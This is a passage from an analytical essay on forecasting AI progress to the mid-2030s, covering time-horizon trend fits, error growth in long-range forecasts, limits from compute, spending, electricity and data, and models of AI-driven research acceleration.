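Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts Ge and colleagues' paper at the top of a list of failed predictions that a trend was about to flatten, ahead of forecasts of solar power and birth rates. The article's main point is that every exponential must end, but not necessarily when someone analyses it. That is a fair criticism of the fit, but the article treats the curve as a firmer prediction than the paper did. Ge and colleagues wrote that they weren't trying to produce a rigorous forecast, called continued exponential growth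 plausible, and called for later data to be used to choose between the models. They wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile. The 2025 data didn't constrain the curve enough to rule out a sigmoid or to show where its ceiling was.

Their argument about breakthroughs is stronger. They proved that if capability is the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points, it grows roughly exponentially until the last one and then levels off. The technology behind each sigmoid adds a steady rate of growth before its inflection point and almost nothing afterwards, so the overall growth rate is proportional to the number of technologies still improving quickly. With five technologies, it would fall in steps from five units to four, then three, and eventually to zero.

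Time horizons have instead grown faster since 2024. In this model, that requires new technologies to keep arriving, or newer ones to improve faster than older ones did. Extending the exponential to 2036 therefore assumes that developers will keep finding improvements as important as reasoning training. They have done so for years and may well continue, but a curve fitted to past results can't show whether they will.

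### Testing whether the slope has changed

A forecaster also has to decide whether to use the seven-month doubling time of the whole record or the faster recent one. One test is to check whether two lines with different slopes fit log h much better than a single straight line does. Two lines will always fit at least as well as one because they have more constants, and someone who tries every possible break date will find a convincing one in many series that contain only noise.

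Epoch AI dealt with this by testing predictions. It fitted each curve to early data, used it to predict later results, then added one more data point and repeated the process. An extra constant that only describes noise makes such predictions worse. Epoch AI mainly scored each curve by its typical error over the next six months. It also dropped individual data points to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

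The study compared how well eight curves predicted four measures of AI capability, using data from 2022 or 2023 onwards. Progress sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics tests. For these three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the new growth rate precisely.

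For the fourth measure, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Besides the shortage of earlier data, Epoch AI cites the benchmark's rules, which allow models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It says developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions.

Programming and mathematics dominate the other three measures partly because few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models to show a long trend. Developers have also pushed hardest in these fields, because automatic checking makes training easier. WeirdML V2 also tests programming, so even within this field, the acceleration may depend on how closely a test resembles the training. Naam sees a growing gap between forecasts and real work, which fits this pattern. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly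 than in extrapolations of METR's chart.

The study is a limited guide to the next decade because none of its eight curves has a ceiling. Five can only accelerate or stay straight, and the others consist of straight lines, so the study can't compare continued growth with a levelling off. A curve that predicts six months well may also predict ten years badly. A hyperbolic curve, for instance, can do well over six months and then reach infinity before 2036.

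There may have been a second acceleration since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. These figures come from Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Most of the earlier period already included reasoning models, so their arrival alone can't explain the change. But the later period is only a year long, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

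Other forecasters expect the faster growth to be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training on a model's own successes and failures) took up so much of developers' computing budgets that it could no longer expand as quickly. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, though the prediction allows until the end of 2027.

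A forecaster who isn't sure whether the slope has changed can make one forecast with the old slope and another with the new one, then give each forecast a probability. Using only recent data avoids the bias of an outdated trend, but the shorter record makes the slope much less certain.

### How the error grows with distance

The confidence interval around a fitted line is usually too narrow for a ten-year forecast. An ordinary regression treats a year of unusually fast progress as a temporary departure from the line, after which the trend continues as if nothing had happened. In technology, such gains tend to last, since nobody forgets how to build the better model. A *random walk with drift* allows for this, because each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

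y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + n

Here y is the logarithm of the time horizon and μ is the average yearly growth, called the drift. The last term, n, is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation s, independent of the shocks in other years.

Two things can go wrong with a forecast made t years ahead. The first is that t new shocks will occur. Variances of independent shocks add up, so their total variance is s²t. The second is that nobody knows the true drift. A forecaster with m years of data estimates it as the average of m yearly changes, and the variance of that average is s²/m. The forecast multiplies the estimated drift by t, which multiplies the variance by t² and gives s²t²/m. Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the two parts can be added:

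variance of the forecast error = s²(t + t²/m)

METR's record covers roughly seven years, which gives these standard deviations:

| Years ahead | t + t²/7 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.07s |
| 3 | 4.29 | 2.07s |
| 5 | 8.57 | 2.93s |
| 10 | 24.3 | 4.93s |

A ten-year forecast is therefore about 4.6 times as uncertain as a one-year forecast. Uncertainty about the drift becomes the larger part once the forecast covers a longer period than the record, and at ten years it accounts for 14.3 of the 24.3. Testing more models from the same seven years would hardly help, because the precision of the drift estimate depends on how much time the record covers. Even if the drift were known perfectly, the standard deviation at ten years would be 3.16s.

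By the same formula, using only the most recent three years of data raises the ten-year standard deviation from 4.9s to 6.6s. The larger error may be worth accepting if the slope has changed, because the longer record would then give the wrong drift.

An error in measuring today's best model adds the same amount to the variance of a forecast of any length. The interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. If s is around one doubling, this adds roughly 0.8 to a variance of 24.3 for a ten-year forecast and to a variance of 1.14 for a one-year forecast.

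### Testing the formula on other technologies

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested this formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. For every possible starting year in each technology's history, it estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and predicted the costs that followed. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

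The errors were larger for forecasts further ahead, growing much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The main reason is that the shocks weren't independent, since one year of unusually fast progress tended to follow another. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with one extra constant, the same for every technology, the predicted spread of errors matched the actual spread well. Using more past data also improved the forecasts, up to 16 years, the longest period they could properly test.

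Their correction raises the ten-year standard deviation for a seven-year record from 4.9s to about 6.5s, although the corrected formula is only approximate for such short records. Having to estimate s from seven yearly changes also raises the expected squared error by half and makes extreme errors more likely than under a normal distribution.

Applying this to AI requires a value for s. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically. In natural logarithms, s was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A seven-month doubling time is a rate of 1.19 a year, faster than any of their 53 technologies. The fastest, DNA sequencing, improved at 0.84. If the relationship still holds at 1.19, s is about 0.92, or 1.3 doublings a year.

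The basic formula then gives a ten-year standard deviation of 6.6 doublings, compared with expected growth of 17.1 doublings. One standard deviation either side of the central forecast for 2036 would span about 20 to about 185,000 working years. At one doubling every seven months, 6.6 doublings take nearly four years, so a forecast date in the mid-2030s could easily be four years too early or too late.

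This margin is much wider than the 10% variation in doubling times that ErnestScribbler found, which reflects only the treatment of human completion times. The random walk also covers unusually good or bad luck in the past seven years and whatever might happen in the next ten. The uncertainty about past luck alone makes the yearly growth rate uncertain by about 30%.

Even with such a wide range, the model gives only a 0.5% to 5% chance, depending on which corrections the forecaster applies, that time horizons will not be longer in 2036 than they are now. A stall is more likely than that, because progress could also continue until 2031 and then stop. The model also assumes that the drift never changes. It can produce a run of bad years, but it doesn't include physical limits or money shortages that would hold progress down permanently.

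Farmer and Lafond's test does include real changes of trend, which happened in several of their technologies but weren't large or common enough to ruin the forecasts overall. But their sample may make such changes look rarer than they are, because they started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that hadn't improved significantly over their whole record. One of those was nuclear power, which became more expensive. Someone forecasting its costs early on could not have known to leave it out.

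Adding production data doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on trends over time with forecasts based on Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. In the vast majority of cases, the two sets of forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. A model of AI progress based on computing power and money may likewise share the errors of a simple trend, although it can show when those inputs are likely to run short.

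## Projecting computing power, money, energy and data to the mid-2030s

Anyone who extends a capability trend to 2036 also assumes that developers can keep increasing the inputs that produced it. This assumption is easier to check than the trend itself, because analysts can count chips, dollars and kilowatt-hours, and can already foresee limits on some of them.

The procedure is the same for every input. The forecaster finds out how much developers use now and how fast that amount is growing, then looks for the limit that growth will reach first. If use is x, grows g-fold a year and cannot exceed L, it reaches the limit in

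log(L/x)/log(g)

years. The forecaster then asks what could replace the input once it runs short. When growth is fast, even a large mistake about the limit makes little difference to the date. At fivefold growth a year, a limit ten times higher is only 1.4 years further away.

### The 2025 projections and the 2026 figures

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI extended the trend in each input by five years and looked for reasons the trends might not continue. If they do continue, the largest models of 2030 would take about 10^29 operations to train, which would have taken the largest computing cluster of 2020 more than 3,000 years. A cluster for such a model would cost about $200 billion, and the training run would need around 10 gigawatts of power. Only the largest power plants produce that much. Epoch AI found no clear obstacle before 2030 and considered investment the main uncertainty.

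The table compares its yearly growth rates with later figures from three sources: Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026; *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an analysis by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026; and *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA).

| Input | Growth per year in *AI in 2030* | Growth per year in 2026 sources |
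|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | 4- to 5-fold | 5-fold |
| Cost of training a leading model | 2- to 3-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.49-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips | 2.3-fold (installed) | 2.5-fold (newly sold) |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 2- to 3-fold | 5.5-fold in 2026 so far |
| Electricity used for AI | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold in 2025 |

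Most inputs have grown at least as fast as Epoch AI projected, and revenue has grown much faster. Epoch AI expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030. According to 80,000 Hours, they were already earning about $100 billion a year by autumn 2026.

A training run of 10^29 operations by 2030 still looks possible. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If training used 40% of that capacity, the run would take Colossus 2 more than five years. Finishing in nine months would take seven times the computing power, equal to about 10 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, so three sites of that size would be enough.

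Growth through the mid-2030s may be uneven. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch AI's posts, includes a forecast that no single data center will be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which sizes should return to trend. A forecaster who saw only the next year's data could mistake that pause for the start of a lasting slowdown.

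### Why the compute trend cannot last ten years

Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year. Spending on the largest training run must then grow about 2.9-fold a year (4/1.4), which compounds to a 36,000-fold increase over ten years.

Current estimates imply an even larger increase in spending. If compute grows fivefold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, spending must grow about 3.4-fold a year, or 180,000-fold in ten years. Epoch AI reports similar growth in training costs, at 3.5-fold a year.

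In 2025, Epoch AI put the computing cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so $1 billion is a reasonable round figure for 2026. A 36,000-fold increase would raise that to $36 trillion, about a third of annual world output, and a 180,000-fold increase to $180 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

At current rates, a single training run would cost $1 trillion in about 2032. For comparison, the IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) forecasts that the world will invest $1.6 trillion in electricity supply and infrastructure in 2026. Spending $10 trillion on a training run, nearly a tenth of world output, could sustain the trend for only another 1.9 years.

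For training compute over ten years, the forecaster who assumes the trend will continue has to justify that forecast, rather than the one who predicts a break as is usual, because the arithmetic already gives a reason to expect a break. The justification would have to involve either far cheaper computing or an economy that AI has made many times larger. Epoch AI cites an economic model in which a large enough training run could automate all work and the best level of AI investment soon exceeds 10% of world output. Even spending on that scale would not sustain the trend to 2036 unless output also grew enormously.

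Cheaper chips could help, but the rate of improvement is uncertain. If performance per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, a dollar will buy 14 times as much computing in 2036 as now, and at 1.49-fold a year, 54 times as much. The higher rate comes from data since 2023, when performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A single jump in three years is weak evidence for a ten-year rate. Physical limits do seem to leave room for the higher rate, since the theoretical analysis that Epoch AI cites allows at least another 50-fold improvement in AI hardware.

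### How many chips one training run can use

Training compute has grown about twice as fast as the world's supply of AI computing power because each leading training run has used a larger share of that supply, but the share cannot exceed 100%. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a leading run occupied about 2.5% of installed AI chips while it lasted. If the share doubles every year, it will reach 40% in 2029 and 80% in 2030. Developers also use 60% to 80% of their computing power to serve customers, and several developers compete for the same supply. The largest runs will therefore probably grow more slowly before 2030, at a rate closer to that of the total supply.

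Longer training runs can slightly postpone the limit on chip share. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but that runs longer than about nine months are a poor investment because a competitor who starts later, with better chips and methods, can overtake them. On the current trend, runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs kept lengthening for two more years, the limit would arrive about one year later. Even that may be optimistic, because *AI in 2030* cites reports that leading runs had settled at around two months.

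The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all of the world's leading AI chips, and 80,000 Hours estimates that they already take up about half of its most advanced production capacity, much of which used to make phone chips. One more doubling would use all of that capacity, and the supply could then grow only as fast as TSMC builds new plants. Those plants need lithography machines, which print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year.

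The 20% figure comes largely from remarks by one semiconductor analyst, Dylan Patel, and depends on how much money is available. TSMC has spent only about $150 billion on plants and equipment in the past five years. If AI companies earned trillions of dollars, they could pay for a much larger expansion, though new plants would still take years to build.

Money also limits the total supply. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly on data centres, and expects 75% more in 2026, or about $700 billion. If computing power continued to grow 2.5-fold a year and became 1.49 times cheaper each year, spending would have to grow about 1.7-fold a year and would pass $10 trillion in about 2032.

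### Electricity

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could afford to pay two or three times as much for it. Their problem is getting enough of it where and when they need it.

The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. That would be about 3% of the world's electricity. AI-focused data centres would triple their use to 465 TWh (Enlit). The agency's November 2026 outlook gives a similar total of about 1,000 TWh (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*), based on governments' stated policies (Euronews, 2026, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*).

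These projections already include a slowdown. Electricity use by AI data centres grew 50% in 2025, whereas tripling in five years means growth of about 25% a year. Another five years at 50% would bring their electricity use to nearly 1,200 TWh. The IEA has kept its central projection close to its 2025 projection, despite the surge in investment, because shortages of equipment and grid connections have made faster growth less likely.

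*AI in 2030* had expected faster growth but a lower total, about 1.2% of world electricity, or roughly 320 TWh. Epoch AI started from an estimate of 10 TWh in 2023, while the IEA's figures imply about 155 TWh for AI data centres in 2025. Epoch AI also assumed a world total of 26,300 TWh for 2030, but the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) gives 28,600 TWh for 2025, so such projections are safer to compare in terawatt-hours than in percentages.

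Projected electricity use also gives a rough check on projected chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that leading training runs have used about three times as much energy each year and four to five times as much compute, so the computing done per kilowatt-hour has grown about 1.5-fold a year. If the same is true of AI data centres in general, the 25% annual growth in electricity use that the IEA projects would let computing power grow about 1.9-fold a year. Chip sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, so either their growth will slow before 2030 or AI will use more electricity than the IEA expects. The agency thinks demand could be higher after 2030, once investment has relieved the shortages.

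Power can be much scarcer locally than globally. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, about the peak demand of the United Kingdom, according to 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the November outlook. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, and some in the United States plan to generate their own power from gas. But the IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses, and gas turbines are scarce too. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030.

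### Lead times and the size of the bet

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Other parts of the supply chain can take longer. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and advanced chip packaging as bottlenecks. Its main report projects that the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, will last at least until the end of 2027.

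Long lead times slow growth because investors have to commit money before they know whether the previous generation has paid off. According to *AI in 2030*, the hardware for the largest clusters became 1.9 times as expensive each year. With a lead time of two years, a company that wants to stay on this trend must order a cluster nearly four times as expensive as today's. If larger projects took five years because they needed new chip plants and power lines, it would have to order one 25 times as expensive. Fewer investors will take that risk, so growth can slow well before any resource runs out.

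In 2025, Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI made a simple model of these lead times. 80,000 Hours reports that the model roughly matches a more detailed projection by the AI Futures Project, in which compute growth slows gradually after 2028.

Lead times also make the first two or three years of a compute forecast easier to predict than the rest, because most of the data centres that will train models in 2028 are already under construction or on order, while hardly anyone has committed money for 2034. The IEA's investment projection is cautious even for the near term. According to the Chinese report, the IEA projects about $4 trillion of investment in data centres by 2030, after $565 billion in 2025. That averages $800 billion a year over five years, only a little more than the largest technology companies alone plan to spend on all capital projects in 2026.

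### Paths for training compute to 2036

A forecaster can combine these limits by lowering the growth rate when each is likely to take effect. The paths below start with fivefold growth a year. Growth falls to 2.5-fold when training runs can no longer take a larger share of the chips, and to 1.5-fold when chip plants become the limit. Costs start at $1 billion in 2026, on the assumption that performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year.

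| Path | Growth in training compute by 2036 | Equivalent years of present growth | Cost of the largest run in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold throughout | 10 million-fold | 10 | $180 trillion |
| 5-fold to 2029, 2.5-fold to 2032, then 1.5-fold | 10,000-fold | 5.7 | $180 billion |
| 5-fold to 2028, 2.5-fold to 2030, then 1.5-fold | 1,800-fold | 4.7 | $33 billion |
| 5-fold to 2028, then 1.5-fold | 640-fold | 4.0 | $12 billion |

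The three slower paths all end at about a thousandth of the unbroken trend or less. They differ much less from one another, because most of the growth in each comes early. A forecaster who accepts these limits should expect training compute to grow about as much in the next ten years as it would in four to six years at the present rate.

The cost estimates for the two slowest paths are probably too low, because a chip shortage would raise chip prices. The compute projections for all three paths could also be too low if AI systems help design chips and build plants much faster. Even at 1.5-fold a year, compute keeps growing, so none of these paths by itself implies a stall in capability.

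### When human-written text runs out

Developers have trained language models mainly on text from the internet, and the training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that there are between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens of public human-written text (a token is a word or part of a word). The largest training runs could use all of it before 2030, and perhaps before 2027.

The best-known forecasts of when developers will run out of text come from Pablo Villalobos and colleagues. In 2022 they expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. Their 2024 revision gave a range of 2026 to 2032 for all public human-written text. This range is hard to narrow because a tenfold difference in the estimated stock of text moves the date by 2.3 years if data use keeps growing at its present rate.

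Images, video and audio might increase the stock of data tenfold, enough for another 2.3 years of growth at 2.7-fold a year. Ten more years at that rate would need training sets about 20,000 times as large as today's, and people have produced far less data than that. A compute trend that depended on human data would therefore end within the decade, even with unlimited chips and money.

Since 2024, developers have been able to use much more compute without more human text, because in reinforcement learning a model generates most of its own training data. According to an estimate reported by Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model to reason using tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems and answers, from which R1 generated trillions of tokens. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning used a tiny part of training compute in 2024 and now uses the majority,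 so its compute can no longer grow much faster than the total.

The shortage of text has therefore not stopped compute from growing, as some people expected it would, but the substitute has its own limits. A model can generate only what it already has some chance of producing, and it may never develop certain important skills by itself. Developers also need new problems that are hard enough to teach the model something and have answers a computer can check. Such problems are easy to find in programming and mathematics. For business strategy or writing, developers can have another model grade the answers, but 80,000 Hours notes that this takes longer and uses more compute. A forecast for the 2030s would need to estimate how many good training problems developers can make, and no such estimate has been published, although there are estimates for text.

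### Algorithmic progress

80,000 Hours estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, or threefold a year. Multiplied by fourfold yearly growth in training compute, this gives 12-fold yearly growth in *effective compute*, the compute that would have been needed to get the same result with the old methods.

The threefold estimate for algorithmic progress is much less certain than the compute figures. Analysts can check compute estimates against chip sales, electricity use and satellite images of building sites, but they have to infer algorithmic progress by comparing models that also differ in size, data and cost.

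DeepSeek-V3 shows how much estimates of progress in training methods depend on the comparison used. The final training run for GPT-4 cost about $40 million. DeepSeek reported $6 million for its model, which came out almost two years later. Without adjustments, this is an improvement of about 2.6-fold a year. But chips became cheaper over the same period, and if that accounts for 1.3-fold a year, better methods account for only about twofold. DeepSeek-V3 was also a better model than the original GPT-4, so the true figure should be higher. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better data.

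Estimates also depend on what the analyst counts. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Multiplying that figure by growth in training compute would be a serious mistake, because it covers running models, not training them, and includes better chips as well as better software.

Over ten years, algorithmic progress would increase effective compute about 1,000-fold at a rate of twofold a year, 59,000-fold at threefold and a million-fold at fourfold. By comparison, the difference between fourfold and fivefold annual growth in training compute would compound to only about ninefold over the same period.

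Recent progress may have been faster than the long-run rate. According to Globaia, METR's assessment of Anthropic found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason. METR guesses that AI systems' help with research accounts for about 80% of the speedup. But when METR included models from other companies, the measured speedup fell from twofold to 1.4-fold.

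Algorithmic progress also needs more and more researchers, because each discovery tends to make the next one harder. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025. If the research workforce had to double every one to three years, it would need to be 10 to 1,000 times as large by 2036. 80,000 Hours expects the workforce's growth to slow in the early 2030s unless AI systems can do much of the work by then.

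Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress too. A forecaster who treats compute growth and algorithmic progress as independent will forecast too narrow a range of outcomes. In a simulation, runs with slow compute growth should usually have slower algorithmic progress, unless AI systems have taken over enough of the research to make up for the shortage.

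## Turning projected inputs into projected capability

A forecaster who has projected computing power to 2036 still needs a way to convert it into capability. The simplest forecasting rules ignore computing power and predict benchmark scores from the date.

### Predicting a score directly or in two steps

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six rules for forecasting benchmark scores. A one-step method fits an S-shaped curve directly from a model's training compute or release date to its score. A two-step method first fits a straight line from compute or date to a measure of general capability, then an S-curve from that measure to the score. The S-curve in the two-step method can be fitted to every model tested on the benchmark, including weak ones, while the trend over time is fitted to the few models that were the best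 available when they were released.

Researchers tried two general measures of capability. One is the chess-style Elo rating that each model receives on Chatbot Arena, a site where users see two models' answers and pick the better one. The other, PC-1, is the weighted average of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the differences between models.

The backtest split 38 models into four groups by release date. Each method was fitted to the first group and used to predict the second, then fitted to the first two and used to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models on six benchmarks.

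| Method | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Two steps, through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Two steps, through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two-step methods did best when they started from the release date. The date works for the best models because nearly all of them use the most compute and the newest methods of their time. It is a poor guide to models in general, because a small model can come out on the same day as a large one. The ranking is shaky because there were few of the best models to test on, and some of the test periods lasted only two months.

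Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026. They predicted 87% for models with the best available tools and prompts, and 54% for models in a simple set-up. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model on the benchmark at the time, had scored about 81%, so the first prediction was about six points too high, which is within the backtest's typical error. The second was about 20 points too low, since the best models in a similarly simple set-up scored about 74% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Developers had probably trained the models to do much of what elaborate set-ups used to do for them.

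Their central date for 90% on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026, which seems a little early given the January score. They gave December 2026 as the central date for both 90% on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and matching human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. The 95% interval for RE-Bench runs from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost no result could show that forecast to be wrong.

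Forecasts based on release dates are reasonable for a year or two, but they have a serious weakness over ten years. The release date predicts capability only while compute and AI methods keep improving at their usual pace. If compute growth slows around 2030, as it probably will, these forecasts won't account for the slowdown.

### Deriving time horizons from compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model whose forecasts depend on compute. It starts from the observation that time horizons and the compute that developers used for research and training each grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025.

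Let Y be the time horizon, C the training compute, and A the efficiency of the algorithms, so that A·C is effective compute. Write g(x) for the growth rate of x, meaning the yearly change in its natural logarithm. The model assumes that the time horizon depends only on effective compute. Then

g(Y) = ε·(g(A) + g(C))

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

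The next step explains where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard formula from the economics of innovation, with E as the compute spent on experiments:

g(A) = k·E^λ/A^β

More experiments speed up progress, and the A^β underneath slows it down because ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Suppose E grows steadily. If A falls behind, the fraction rises and algorithmic progress speeds up. If A gets ahead, the fraction falls and progress slows. The two settle into balance when A^β grows as fast as E^λ, which means

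g(A) = (λ/β)·g(E)

This adjustment takes only months at present growth rates. If developers also divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, C and E both grow at the rate g of the total. Putting this into the first equation gives

g(Y) = ε·(1 + λ/β)·g

Since g(Y) and g were both constant from 2019 to 2025, ε must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute will halve the growth rate of time horizons.

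Any two quantities that grow steadily will look proportional, so the history can't show that compute was the cause. Developers also hired more researchers every year. Whitfill and colleagues checked this by adding researchers to the formula for A. Halving compute growth alone then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

They also tested whether ε is constant by comparing models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where models differ in size but not in method. A single value of about 0.45 fitted well across four orders of magnitude of compute, so ten times the effective compute lengthens horizons about 2.8-fold. The trend flattened somewhat among the largest models, though the test covered only two families. If the flattening is real, a slowdown in compute would delay a one-week horizon by seven years in their forecast, rather than two.

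The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its own computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than the simple trend implies. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so it still has more growth left to reach one month when the slowdown begins.

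### An example with compute growth halving in 2030

If the horizon is 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every seven months, it will have doubled 5.3 times by January 2030 and reached about 1,060 hours, or half a working year. If compute growth then halves, each doubling will take 14 months.

| 50% time horizon | Date if compute growth continues | Date if it halves in January 2030 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
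| 1 working month | mid-2028 | mid-2028 | none |
| 1 working year | mid-2030 | early 2031 | 6 months |
| 10 working years | mid-2032 | late 2034 | 2.5 years |
| 100 working years | mid-2034 | late 2038 | 4.4 years |

Every doubling after January 2030 takes twice as long, so the delay equals the time that the old trend would have needed from that date. In November 2036 the horizon would be about 32 working years, compared with 2,000 on the unbroken trend.

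The same rule converts the compute paths for 2036 into capability. The three slower paths, equivalent to 5.7, 4.7 and 4.0 years of growth at the present rate, would give horizons of about 12, 3.6 and 1.6 working years. The lowest figure is still more than 100 times today's horizon, so in this model a severe shortage of compute slows progress but does not stall it.

All these results depend on Whitfill and colleagues' stated assumption that algorithmic progress is limited by compute, not by the supply of researchers. Under this assumption, a million AI researchers using the same chips would add nothing. This rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips.

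### How AI research can feed on itself

If AI systems do part of AI research, algorithms improve faster. Better algorithms make the systems more capable or cheaper to run, so they can do more research. Whether this loop strengthens or weakens depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before.

In the simplest case, AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, so research effort doubles whenever software becomes twice as efficient. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is above 1, research effort grows faster than the amount of research needed for each new doubling of efficiency, and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, research effort grows more slowly than the amount needed, and progress slows down.

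Small differences in r matter because they compound. With a common choice for how quickly ideas get harder to find (β = 1), an r of 1.2 makes each doubling of efficiency take 13% less time than the one before. The eleventh doubling then takes a quarter as long as the first, whereas with an r of 0.8 it takes four times as long.

Experiments also limit the loop, since AI systems can't test ideas faster than their chips allow. The strength of this limit depends on how much research output comes from labour rather than experiments. If labour's share is 67%, a figure for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues cite, multiplying labour by 100 speeds up research about 22-fold. If it is 25%, the same increase speeds up research only about threefold. Estimates of labour's share vary widely, and the share affects the forecast as much as r does.

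*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects to treating AI labour as one quantity. The usual formula implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work that a chip does on those tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still have to do hold up progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more work.

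For efficiency, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, or 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, barely above the threshold. The corresponding figure for the range of tasks is 3.45. Tadepalli calculates it from METR's time horizons and an estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that humans still do. That estimate is based on the lengths of 96 tasks that METR chose to test AI systems, so those lengths may differ greatly from the lengths of real research tasks.

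When Tadepalli allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, both figures were above 1 in 49% of simulations. Only efficiency was too slow in 37%, only range in 7%, and both in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The result is a sign that the data can't settle whether one would happen, mostly because estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

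The model leaves out experiments, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. AI also never takes over the last research tasks in the model, and better-than-human judgement counts only as a gain in efficiency. Those two choices could make an explosion look harder, and nobody knows whether their effect is larger than that of leaving out experiments.

### Two models of automated research

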